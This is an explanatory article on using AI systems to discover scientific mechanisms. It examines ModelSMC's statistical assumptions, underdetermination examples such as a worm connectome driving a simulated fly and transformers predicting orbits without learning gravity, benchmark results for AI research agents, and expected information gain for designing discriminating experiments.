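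The variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*. If the theorem applied to a real run, a biologist could read the total weight of all programs that include a particular channel as the probability that the channel belongs in the model.

The proof makes four assumptions. The first is that the language model has some chance of writing every program with a non-zero posterior probability. Nobody can verify this, and where it fails, the population settles on the posterior among the programs that the language model can reach. The second is that the weights stay below some fixed bound, which is also difficult to verify, though the likelihood estimates are at least finite. The third is that the rewrites are independent after resampling. This is only roughly true, because each rewrite depends on its particle's own history and comments. The fourth is that the marginal likelihood is exact, but ModelSMC estimates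 it from a limited number of simulations.

A further condition is hidden in the weights. When a language model proposes a program with probability *q* but the prior gives it probability *p*, the correct weight is

$$\tilde{w} = p(x_o \mid m)\,\frac{p(m)}{q(m)}$$

The fraction disappears only if the language model proposes each program with exactly the probability the prior assigns it. In ModelSMC, the comments are based on the data and push the proposals towards programs that seem to fit. If the comments make the language model ten times as likely to add a certain channel, programs with that channel should have their weight cut to a tenth. ModelSMC leaves out this correction because no one can calculate *p* or *q* for a whole program. The data therefore count twice, once through the likelihood and once through the proposals. The researchers acknowledge the omission and call the weights a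 practical approximation.

As written, the algorithm also seems to count the same data again at every resampling. If it starts with equal numbers of two models that score 0.20 and 0.09, their correct posterior probabilities are 69 and 31 per cent. Resampling makes 69 per cent of the particles copies of the first model, but each copy keeps its old weight of 0.20, so the first model holds 83 per cent of the total weight. After another resampling it holds 92 per cent. A standard sampler avoids this by resetting the weights after resampling, or by introducing the likelihood gradually, which the paper mentions as a possible extension. The error doesn't change which model leads, but it overstates how strongly the data favour that model.

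The method can still be useful for finding programs, and the researchers present the theorem as a proof of concept. But these limitations mean that a weight of 0.95 in a run with 50 particles should not be read as a 95 per cent probability.

### The experiments

The first experiment tests the resampling without a language model. Wahl and colleagues made 20 random statistical distributions, drew 1,000 data points from one of them, and let ModelSMC pick replacements at random from the 20. They repeated this for five target distributions, ten times each. The correct distribution quickly rose to about 80 per cent of the population and stayed there. This is about the highest share possible, because a fifth of the particles are replaced at random each round and one replacement in 20 is the target by chance (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81). The resampling therefore works when the correct distribution is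 among the candidates, but this was an easy test because, with 1,000 data points, the 19 wrong distributions had almost no likelihood.

The other three experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the programs, and each ran ten times with different random seeds. The first baseline, FunSearch+, is the researchers' extension of FunSearch, a Google DeepMind method that keeps several separate populations of programs, shows the language model some of the high-scoring ones and asks for a better one. The second baseline is ModelSMC with a single particle, which the language model rewrites 150 times in a row, whether or not the last change helped. The figures below give the negative log marginal likelihood of each run's best program, as a median over the ten runs, and lower is better.

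| Task | FunSearch+ | ModelSMC | ModelSMC, one particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | −48,794 | −45,835 | −57,028 |
| Neuron | 254.6 | 256.0 | 243.3 |
| Kidney | not run | 42.9 | 36.5 |

The researchers knew the right answer because they had simulated the epidemic with the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. At each step, a susceptible person catches the disease with probability 1 − exp(−β*I*/*N*), where *I* is the number infected, *N* the population size and β the transmission rate. Each infected person recovers with a fixed probability. The search began from a program in which the sizes of the three groups never changed, and it was scored on 100 simulated outbreaks of 60 steps each.

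For the kidney task, they took a published simulator of how the body regulates potassium and replaced the part that controls aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidney excrete potassium, with a constant. ModelSMC had to write the missing part from 40 measurements that physicians published in 1972. Healthy volunteers had eaten diets high or low in potassium and in sodium, then received potassium chloride through a drip for two hours, while the physicians measured potassium and aldosterone in their blood at five points. They could not run FunSearch+ on this task because it handles only Python and the simulator is written in R.

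In every run, most of the weight went to a narrow family of feedback rules with nearly the same form as the deleted one, and simulations from them followed the measurements closely. Wahl and colleagues conclude that the data were sufficient to rule out broad classes of alternatives. That seems too strong, because a class of mechanisms also gets no weight if the language model never writes it. The deleted formula was published in 2022 and may well have been in Sonnet 4.6's training data. The original simulator's creators had fitted that formula to data rather than deriving it from the hormone's biology. So the search recovered a good summary of how aldosterone responds to potassium, but it did not show how cells produce that response.

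The neuron task began with a Hodgkin-Huxley model that had sodium, potassium and leak currents. The data were ten recordings from mouse cortex in the Allen Institute's public database. The researchers reduced each recording to seven numbers: the spike count, the mean and spread of the resting voltage, and four statistics describing the voltage distribution. The starting code left space for two more ion channels with adjustable settings, and the language model had to fill that space. Its instructions described the cell as firing regularly, without bursts.

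Across the runs, the high-scoring programs added an M-type potassium current. This current switches on slowly as the voltage rises and then opposes further spikes, so the cell fires less and less often during a long stimulus, as many real neurons do. Some programs combined it with a second channel, such as a sodium current that stays on. Others also corrected the voltage at which the potassium flow reverses. In the run the paper illustrates, the best program reproduced how the spikes slow down noticeably better than the starting model.

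The researchers then had a language model sort the 1,445 usable programs from all ten runs by the channels they contained. Programs that added only an M current ranked first in nine of the ten runs. The paper is less clear about whether a second channel helps. It describes the programs with only an M current as having the lowest weights and also ranks them first. This makes sense only if "weight" there means the negative logarithm, in which case the second channel generally made the score worse.

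An M current appears in 1,415 of the 1,445 programs, or 98 per cent, and only ten programs added no channel at all. The nine wins out of ten were therefore wins over other versions of the same idea and a handful of unextended models. The published prompts show how this came about. They contain an example in which the comment on the starting model, written before any extension had been tried, recommends an M current as the "canonical addition" and supplies the equations. The advice was good, since physiologists described this current in 1980 and it is part of the standard models for regularly firing cortical cells. But other slow processes can also make a neuron's firing slow down, such as potassium channels that open in response to calcium. The experiment hardly tested them, and a tenth run with the same language model and prompt adds little to the first nine.

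### What the weighting contributes

The single-particle version had the best median on all three tasks. With ten runs each, the uncertainty intervals overlap for the epidemic and the neuron, so those differences could be due to chance. For the kidney, the intervals do not overlap. They run from 34.9 to 38.3 with one particle and from 41.5 to 45.6 with the full method. Going by the medians, the measurements were about 550 times more probable under the typical best program from the simpler search than under the full method's. Wahl and colleagues describe ModelSMC's performance as on par with the baselines, which is fair for the epidemic and the neuron but overstates its result on the kidney.

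The likely reason is depth, since one particle goes through 150 successive revisions, whereas a population of 50 spreads the same number over 15 rounds. Further tests on the neuron task also suggest that depth helps. Five particles and 150 rounds gave a median of 248, and 150 particles and five rounds gave 267, compared with 256 for the standard setting, though each variant ran only five times and the intervals overlap. If the pattern is real, it is inconvenient, because the best scores come from a small population and the consistency theorem requires a large one.

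Other changes made no clear difference either. The researchers replaced the marginal likelihood with plain squared error, cut the simulations per program from 5,000 to as few as 200, shortened the prompt, gave the language model numbers instead of comments, and swapped Sonnet 4.6 for GPT-5 mini. The medians stayed between 254 and 270. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that the quality of the best program depends mostly on having a competent language model that is shown its previous attempts, and little on the statistics used to choose between them. On the neuron task, ModelSMC used about twice as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) as FunSearch+.

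The case for the probabilistic method therefore has to rest on the weighted population of programs it returns. A single chain of revisions produces one final program and a history, whereas a population can show a biologist that two different second channels explain the recordings about equally well, and that the data don't determine which is right. A researcher who needs a good simulator quickly should probably run the chain, but finding out what else might be going on in the cell requires the population. It would also help to ask the language model explicitly for mechanisms it has not yet tried.

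### Why a high score cannot certify a discovery

The marginal likelihood is calculated from the program, its prior and the observed data. It is a stricter measure than the best fit because it penalizes a model for every setting that would have predicted something else, but it still measures how well the program's output matches the observations. Two programs that give every possible observation the same probability get the same score, whatever their variables are called and whether or not any of those variables correspond to anything in the cell.

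ModelSMC scored the neuron programs on only seven numbers per recording, so two programs with differently shaped spikes could score the same if those numbers agreed. A program's weight also depends on which other programs the language model wrote. Adding one good competing program to the population can halve the leading program's weight, even though neither that program nor the cell has changed.

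The score may help little even when the correct model is among the candidates, as the example of the escaping current shows. The physiologist has recorded 37 spikes a second at a nominal 300 picoamperes. One simulator assumes that all of the current enters the cell, so the leak is its only unknown. The other allows some of the current to escape. The prior spreads the leak evenly between 5 and 15 nanosiemens and the escaping share evenly between 0 and 20 per cent, and the spike count varies by about two, as before. The marginal likelihoods are then about 0.021 for the first simulator, which is wrong, and 0.024 for the second, which is right. If the two start with equal odds, the right one reaches a probability of 53 per cent.

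A longer recording at the same current would hardly change the ratio between the two scores, so the odds would still be about 53 to 47 after a hundred seconds or a thousand. If a language model had written only the first simulator, that simulator would have had a weight of 100 per cent from the start.

Wahl and colleagues treat whether such systems find anything new as a separate question from whether the inference is valid, and say that the answer depends on the application and the data. The prior also makes new mechanisms harder to find. A language model is more likely to write familiar mechanisms than unfamiliar ones, so a process that no one has described starts with a low probability, if the language model writes it at all.

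## How a wrong mechanism can match the data

The simulator with the leakier membrane and the simulator with the escaping current remained about equally likely however long the recording ran. This is underdetermination: the available data fit several incompatible explanations. Two models with different mechanisms can give the same output wherever data exist, although their outputs may differ under conditions nobody has tried. Unlike the restaurant splits in step one, which were rival settings of a single model, these simulators represent the system as made of different parts.

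*Unsatz* (2026), a test of how well AI systems discover models from scratch, begins with an example from ecology. A scientist can count two populations over time and control a nutrient feed, but cannot measure the nutrient inside the vessel. Suppose each population grows more slowly when the other is large. They may be harming each other directly, or they may be competing for the same nutrient.

The two accounts can coincide completely. If the populations harm each other directly, the first one, *N*₁, might follow

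$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = N_1\,(g - aN_1 - bN_2)$$

Here *g* is its growth rate when uncrowded, and *a* and *b* measure how much each population slows it. Now suppose instead that they only share food, in a closed vessel with a fixed total of nutrient, *T*. Each organism locks up a certain amount of nutrient (*c*₁ or *c*₂) until it dies, and what remains free is *R*:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = N_1\,(eR - m), \qquad R = T - c_1N_1 - c_2N_2$$

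Here *e* is the growth per unit of free nutrient and *m* is the death rate. Substituting *R* into the first part gives *N*₁(*eT* − *m* − *ec*₁*N*₁ − *ec*₂*N*₂). This is the direct-harm equation with *g* = *eT* − *m*, *a* = *ec*₁ and *b* = *ec*₂. The second population works the same way, so direct harm can reproduce every growth curve that shared food can produce. Counts from the undisturbed vessel therefore can't establish that food is the cause, however many are taken. The two accounts predict different results only if someone intervenes, for example by adding nutrient, because *T* appears in one and not in the other.

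Overfitting is a different fault, in which a model has enough adjustable numbers to follow the noise in the data as well as the pattern. A curve that bends to pass through every count from the first ten days will miss the counts from the next ten, whose noise is different. Modellers therefore set some data aside before fitting and test the model on them afterwards. This catches overfitting, but it cannot distinguish the two ecological accounts, because they predict the same held-out counts.

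### A worm's wiring and a fly's legs

Both accounts of the vessel are at least biologically reasonable. In *The digital sphinx* (eLife, August 2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues built a model whose central part was obviously wrong and still got it to match the data.

They were responding to Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain and published a video in which the brain appeared to steer a simulated body. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon had combined a published model of the fly's body with part of its visual system and its connectome, the wiring diagram of its neurons. The company joined the pieces using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error to earn a reward.

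Brunton's group kept the fly body but replaced the brain with that of *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons. In the simulation, 148 sensors reported the angles of the fly's legs and body and how fast those angles were changing. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, from which they spread through the worm's network. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending neuron's chemical messenger determined whether it excited or inhibited the next cell. An artificial neural network then converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs. The researchers trained only this last network, rewarding it for imitating the joint movements of real walking flies.

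The hybrid walked realistically, with leg coordination and joint angles close to those of real flies, even though worms have no legs. The fly's brain is about 500 times larger than the worm's, and its legs alone use more motor neurons than the worm has. The worm neurons' activity rose and fell in time with the steps because signals from the moving legs were driving it. A biologist who saw only this activity could easily have mistaken it for the rhythm that controls the legs.

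Brunton and colleagues attribute the result to learning in the trained network. The worm network only had to turn the sensor signals into sufficiently varied activity, which the trained network could then combine to move the legs correctly. They expect that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well.

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, quote an older example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Zhao and colleagues draw on a stricter requirement, which Craver helped formulate. The variables in an explanatory model should correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and the relations between the variables should correspond to the mechanism's causal relations. The sphinx produces good output but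 fails this requirement everywhere between the sensors and the legs.

### What the reviewers doubted

The eLife editors called the work valuable and the evidence for its basic claim solid, but they asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods. The August version is the unrevised preprint.

The most serious gap that reviewers found in *The digital sphinx* is that Brunton's group never tested a random network. One reviewer asked for versions that replaced the worm's wiring with a shuffled copy, a random network or some other simple system. Without these tests, we know that worm wiring is sufficient for fly walking, but not whether it contributed anything. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that other groups should run the same control on their own models.

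Two of the reviewers also doubted that the model is as meaningless as its creators say. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and flies probably walk with the help of simple rhythm-generating circuits, so the training may have made use of a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. The result might then apply mainly to rhythmic behaviour, and a worm network might do much worse at tasks such as steering a fly by sight. This seems a fair limit on how far the result generalises. Even so, the model's ability to walk like a fly doesn't show that it works like a fly's brain, because the rhythm would still come from a worm's wiring.

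One reviewer asked how the researchers could have known that the model was useless if they had not built it that way on purpose. If they had used a fly connectome and connected the sensors sensibly, the walking might have looked the same, and the paper gives no test that would distinguish the two models by their results. Eon faced this problem. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that, without published details, nobody could say whether Eon's fly was more accurate than a random network. Eon's head of engineering agreed that it was not a full copy of a fly. Eon itself calls the activity in the model's visual system somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

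Real biological knowledge would certainly rule out the worm, but it would not rule out every wrong mechanism. *Connectomes*, an overview of wiring data, explains that even a correct wiring diagram leaves a lot undetermined. It does not record whether a connection excites or inhibits, so modellers infer this from the predicted chemical messenger, and they estimate the connection's strength from the number of synapses. Brunton and colleagues add that combining an accurate model of the brain with an accurate model of the body is meaningless if the connection between them is arbitrary. They are more hopeful about models that combine wiring with recordings and other experiments, including one that Macke co-authored, which have predicted some features of real neural activity. Such constraints help with the parts of a model they cover, but a flexible trained component elsewhere in the model can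 compensate for almost any mistake.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

The sphinx's creators put the wrong mechanism in by hand. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learned to predict well enough would find the right one by itself. They chose planetary orbits because astronomers had been able to predict them before knowing the mechanism. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be by using ellipses to describe their orbits. Decades later, Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

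The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On solar systems left out of training, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect, so by the usual test it had not overfitted. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that predicts no movement.

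To find out what the network based its predictions on, the researchers tested how it learned new tasks from very little data. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies involved. The researchers made 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples of a simple function of the state. They retrained a copy of the network on each dataset and checked how it filled in the remaining values. A network that organised orbits by their state would treat orbits in similar states alike. This one often gave different answers for such orbits, and it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

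They also trained the network to output the gravitational force itself. Even with true forces supplied for 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system, its predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger version with thousands of simulated systems, they used a program that searches for formulas to summarise the forces it predicted. The correct law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. From five samples of solar systems the program returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. When the researchers gave a simple prediction method the true states instead, the same program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

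These formulas do not show that the network had learned five laws of gravity, because a formula-searching program returns a formula for any input, including errors with no pattern. But the comparison does show that a consistent law could be found and that the network's predictions did not follow it. Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the force task to three commercial language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without saying that the numbers were forces. The results were mostly poor, but they are weak evidence about language models in general, because the test used only five solar systems and the models are now well out of date.

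Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why prediction can succeed without the right mechanism. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal next moves. When the researchers retrained one to draw the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong but still drew a board that allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. Training had rewarded the network for legal moves, and many different boards allow the same legal moves.

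### A constraint that brings Newton back

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, responded that the network had failed partly because of how Vafa's group set it up. The group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added a little noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

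The network then predicted well, but its method was still closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. When it was given the last 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues gave it only the last two positions, its activity encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

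A short calculation shows why two positions have this effect. For a small time step Δ*t*, the next position is very nearly

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} \approx \mathbf{r}_i + (\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1}) + \mathbf{a}_i\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends its path towards the sun, and the acceleration **a** is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network given only two positions cannot fit an ellipse of unknown shape, so to predict well it has to calculate the bend, which amounts to calculating the force.

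This is the best evidence here that prior knowledge can identify the right mechanism. The constraint requires only that the future depend on the immediate past, as it does in a great many physical systems. It includes nothing about gravity or the square of the distance. But a researcher who chose the network with the lowest error would never have arrived at this constraint, because the Keplerian network, which had the longer memory, predicted more accurately.

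The constraint also helped because Liu and colleagues already knew the form of Newton's equation and chose two positions to match it. They could check for the force because they knew what to look for. They acknowledge that the network does not output a law, and that a system making discoveries on its own would need a way to extract one. Their task was also easier because the central mass was the same in every orbit, so the network never had to learn how the pull depends on it. They speculate that the Newtonian network will perform better in situations unlike its training data, which would be the main practical reason to want it.

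### Is this the normal situation?

In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, McCormick (2026) argues that the worm-brained fly and the simulated solar system are typical cases, not curiosities. Scientists rarely observe the cause they are interested in. They observe proxies, which are measurements related to the cause, such as symptoms or test scores. The pattern in the proxies depends on both the hidden cause and how it affects the measurements, and many combinations of the two produce the same pattern.

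McCormick, a statistician and sociologist at the University of Washington, considers the set of all mechanisms that would produce the observed pattern. A question about the mechanism is "identified" if it has the same answer under every mechanism in the set. In the closed vessel, "Does the first population grow more slowly when there is more of the second?" is identified because the answer is yes under both accounts, but "Would extra nutrient help?" is not, because the answer depends on which account is correct.

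If two mechanisms in the set give different answers, any method that reports a single answer will be wrong at least half the time in the worst case. Because the data look the same under both mechanisms, the method gives the first mechanism's answer with the same probability, *p*, whichever is true. The method is therefore wrong with probability 1 − *p* if the first mechanism is true, and with probability at least *p* if the second is. Since *p* and 1 − *p* add up to 1, one of them must be at least a half. This holds for any amount of data, so more data of the same kind cannot help.

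McCormick's historical example is the theory that bad air, or miasma, caused epidemics. Outbreaks were more common near sewers and swamps, and cleaning up often improved people's health. But germs in dirty water would have produced the same pattern, so more reports of smells and deaths could not have shown which theory was right. Researchers had to compare water sources and, later, study the microbes in the laboratory.

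Measuring more things can make it harder to rule out a wrong mechanism. If researchers record 20 quantities and sort each into low, medium and high, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations. A million patients could cover at most a million of these, and would probably cover far fewer because the quantities tend to vary together. Mechanisms that make the same predictions for the combinations in the data can still disagree about all the others.

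The claim that a wrong mechanism can "generically" match the data goes somewhat further than the mathematics. Two of the paper's three formal results show that proxies cannot determine the scale or labelling of a hidden quantity, so a cause and its logarithm can explain the same data equally well. This matters for claims that an effect is proportional to its cause, but two models that differ only in scale usually support the same medical decisions. The worrying cases are those like miasma, where rival explanations lead to different actions. The paper shows convincingly that such cases exist and that data alone cannot exclude them, but it does not measure how common they are.

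### Mendel's peas with the labels removed

McCormick also simulated Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, then crossed the offspring with one another. In the next generation, the four combinations of shape and colour appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel explained this by hereditary factors that each plant has in pairs, one from each parent. But two weighted coin flips, one giving round seeds and the other yellow seeds three quarters of the time, produce the same ratio without any inheritance.

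The explanations lead to different predictions for a testcross, in which a breeder crosses one of the hybrid plants with a wrinkled green one. Mendel's theory predicts equal numbers of all four types, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1. McCormick trained 60 small neural networks on 6,000 simulated offspring from the original crosses, then used them to predict the offspring of a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. Among networks that fitted the data almost equally well, the predicted probabilities had an average spread of 0.095. The spread fell to 0.029 when the training data included additional kinds of cross, each labelled.

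The improvement is real but less impressive than it looks, because the additional data included testcrosses. The second set of networks had been trained on examples of the case in question, while the first had to extrapolate. The simulation mostly confirms that the right experiment settles the question. Mendel had both the right experiments and a narrow set of hypotheses to test with them, and McCormick attributes his success to the combination.

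### Many explanations, one story

A scientist who asks a language model why a pattern occurs usually gets one fluent explanation, even when the data allow several. McCormick calls this "narrative collapse". People do it too, but language models make it quick and easy, and in a long conversation their later answers may build on the first explanation instead of reconsidering it. Listing possible factors doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because the list also has to make clear which explanations exclude one another and what evidence would distinguish between them.

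McCormick acknowledges that how often this happens is an open question. The ModelSMC neuron experiment looks like a mild case, since nearly all of its programs contained the potassium current recommended in an early comment.

McCormick proposes three standards for any work that claims to have found a mechanism. Researchers would write a "mechanism card" that lists their assumptions about the mechanism and the measurements, what those assumptions establish, and at least one result that would prove the mechanism wrong. If the data fit more than one explanation, they would include a "multiplicity statement" that reports the surviving explanations or the range of answers those explanations give. They would also have to evaluate the mechanism on tests where its rivals predict something different, not only on how well it predicts more data of the same kind.

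For the neuron with the leaky pipette, the modelers might state on the card that the leak is constant and that all the injected current enters the cell. They would propose a recording at 250 picoamperes as the test, because the fitted model and the real cell fire at different rates at that current. In the multiplicity statement, they would write that a leakier membrane and an escaping current explain the existing recording about equally well. This requires no new mathematics, and it would have exposed the doubtful assumption before anyone published a value for the leak.

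McCormick argues that simplicity, which scientists can use to choose between models that fit equally well, is itself an assumption about the world, and that researchers who rely on it should say which kind of simplicity they mean and what else remains possible. The same applies to the marginal likelihood, because how it ranks models depends on their priors. McCormick agrees that science often makes progress without identifying anything uniquely, and asks only that people describe partial evidence as partial.

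This position already takes into account the reply that prior knowledge narrows the set of possible mechanisms. Conservation laws, symmetries and known anatomy all rule some out, and McCormick cites AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a complex model that succeeded with the help of such constraints and of blind tests against known structures. But false assumptions also rule out mechanisms, and can exclude the right one, as happened when physicians assumed that disease came from the air.

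### Hiding known mechanisms in real data

In real research nobody knows the correct mechanism in advance, so it is hard to tell how well AI systems cope with all this. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) built MechHypoBench, a benchmark in which the correct mechanism is known. They took mechanisms from 244 published papers in 14 fields, turned each into a set of processes with equations and numbers, and applied these to 150 real datasets from other sources.

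In one example, molecules gradually block the surface of a catalyst. The researchers match this mechanism's variables to columns in an unrelated dataset according to four roles: the factor under study, the surrounding context, the earlier history and the stage of the process. They then use the hidden mechanism to calculate a response for each row and add some noise. The conditions keep the gaps and groupings of real data, but the responses are artificial and their cause is known. The researchers also replace the original terms with neutral labels so that an agent cannot simply recall the paper.

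The agent analyses the data and writes a hypothesis in ordinary language. The researchers score it on pairs of withheld conditions that differ in only one respect, such as concentration. A separate language model reads only the hypothesis and judges whether it implies that the response will rise, fall or stay the same from one condition to the other. The score is the percentage of pairs for which this judgement matches the hidden mechanism.

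| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| The hidden mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.2% | 34.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| A mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
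| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

Codex and Claude Code are general agents that can run their own analyses, while AI-Scientist-v2 is designed for research. Codex did better than AI-Scientist-v2 with the same language model, so the research design did not help. On a subset of 40 tasks, AutoDiscovery, another research system, scored about 27 per cent, while Codex scored 47 per cent on the easy tasks and 36 per cent on the hard ones.

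Some agents did worse on the hard tasks than a mechanism that had nothing to do with the data, partly because of how the researchers scored the tasks. Depending on the setup, the general agents failed to return a valid answer in between 11 and 86 of the 300 tasks, and the researchers scored those as if the agent had offered no hypothesis. A mismatched mechanism also implies definite predictions, some of which will be right by luck, while a vague hypothesis may imply none.

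The best agent also did worse than a simple statistical baseline on the easy tasks, which is harder to explain away. Xie and colleagues classed a task as easy if a baseline that considers each factor separately got one to three of ten comparisons wrong. The baseline was therefore right at least 70 per cent of the time on these tasks, while the best agent was right 65 per cent. The baseline does have an advantage, because it answers directly, while another language model has to interpret the agent's prose. On the hard tasks, where the baseline was right at most 40 per cent of the time, the best agent did better.

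Some of these failures occurred because the agents missed evidence they already had, rather than because of underdetermination. When the researchers gave two of the agents summaries of how the response varied across conditions, their scores rose by 10 percentage points, although the summaries contained no new data. The researchers did not establish that the visible data fit only one mechanism in each task, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the remaining gap a perfect analyst could close.

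It also does not test how much prior knowledge would help. Access to a library of general scientific instructions made little consistent difference, but the neutral labels are meant to keep agents from using the specialist knowledge that would let a chemist discard most hypotheses at once. With the original labels, agents would probably score higher, but it would be difficult to tell whether they had reasoned from the data or remembered the paper. Even a perfect score would not establish what the mechanism's parts are, because two mechanisms that imply the same rises and falls in every withheld comparison get the same score.

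## How new experiments separate models that fit equally well

When two mechanisms make the same predictions for all the existing data, a chemist can run a new experiment under conditions where their predictions differ. None of the three steps in Anthropic's guest post is devoted to this, and the methods for choosing the next experiment come from other researchers. Most of these methods use interventions, which are deliberate changes to a system.

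### A drug that leaves the blood by two routes

Suppose a drug leaves the blood through the kidneys, which pass it into the urine, and through the liver, which breaks it down. If *C* is the concentration in the blood, and *k*ₖ and *k*ₗ are the rates for the kidneys and the liver, then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -(k_K + k_L)\,C, \qquad C(t) = C_0\,e^{-(k_K + k_L)\,t}$$

Only the sum of the two rates affects the curve. Blood samples from a healthy patient show that this sum is 0.3 per hour, which gives a half-life of ln 2 / 0.3, or 2.3 hours. The curve is the same whether the rates are 0.2 for the kidneys and 0.1 for the liver or the reverse, so further blood samples cannot show which split is correct.

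The difference matters if the patient's kidneys fail. If the kidneys had been removing most of the drug, only the liver's rate of 0.1 per hour is left, and the half-life rises to 6.9 hours. If the liver had been removing most of it, a rate of 0.2 per hour is left, and the half-life rises only to 3.5 hours. A doctor who assumes the wrong split will give such a patient twice the right dose, or half of it.

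An experimenter could find out by tying off the blood vessels to a rat's kidneys. In the model, this means setting *k*ₖ to zero and leaving everything else alone, which assumes that the liver works as usual. Long-standing kidney failure in people often slows the breakdown of drugs in the liver too, so comparing these patients with healthy people is a less reliable test than operating on the rat.

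The doctor can also settle the question without intervening, by collecting the healthy patient's urine and measuring how much of the drug comes out unchanged. One split predicts two thirds of the dose and the other predicts one third. Like the operation, this test works because the two explanations predict different results.

### Expected information gain

Usually there are many possible experiments and more than two surviving models, so researchers need a way to rank the experiments before running any of them. The standard measure, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, is expected information gain. It is the amount by which an experiment will reduce the uncertainty about which model is right, averaged over the results it might have:

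$$\mathrm{EIG}(\chi) = H\big[p(m \mid D)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[H\big[p(m \mid D, y, \chi)\big]\Big]$$

Here χ (chi) is the experiment, *y* is its result, *D* is the existing data and *m* is a model. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Two equally probable models have an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to zero if one of them becomes certain. The formula averages over *y* because nobody knows the result yet. The probability of each result is the average of the surviving models' predictions, weighted by each model's current probability.

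Suppose the two splits for the drug are equally probable and a concentration reading is typically off by 10 per cent of the starting level. To keep the arithmetic short, the experimenter notes only whether the reading falls above or below the midpoint between the two predictions.

| Measurement | Drug left if mostly kidney | Drug left if mostly liver | Chance of pointing to the wrong split | Expected gain |
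|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy animal, after 7 hours | 12% | 12% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Kidneys blocked, after 1 hour | 90% | 82% | 33% | 0.08 bits |
| Kidneys blocked, after 7 hours | 50% | 25% | 11% | 0.51 bits |
| Kidneys blocked, after 24 hours | 9% | 1% | 34% | 0.08 bits |

Besides blocking the kidneys, the experimenter has to measure the drug at the right time. After one hour, little of the drug has been eliminated under either split, and after a day nearly all of it has. The two curves are furthest apart at about seven hours, when a single reading is about six times as informative as one taken early or late.

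The same quantity can be written in another way, which explains why disagreement between models is what counts:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\chi) = H\big[p(y \mid \chi, D)\big] - \sum_m p(m \mid D)\,H\big[p(y \mid m, \chi, D)\big]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the result when we don't know which model is right. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we did. With the kidneys blocked for seven hours, the result is equally likely to fall on either side of the midpoint if we don't know the split (1 bit), but anyone who knew the split could predict the side with 89 per cent confidence (0.49 bits). The difference is 0.51 bits. If all the models predict the same distribution of results, the two terms are equal and the experiment can't distinguish the models. This is true even of a very unpredictable result if the unpredictability is only noise. The best experiment is one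 where each model makes a fairly definite prediction and the predictions differ.

Neuroscientists already look for such experiments when they compare models of vision. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte of Columbia University gives an example in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). People and models recognize ordinary handwritten digits almost perfectly, so those images cannot separate the models. Researchers therefore generate an image that one model classifies as a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see.

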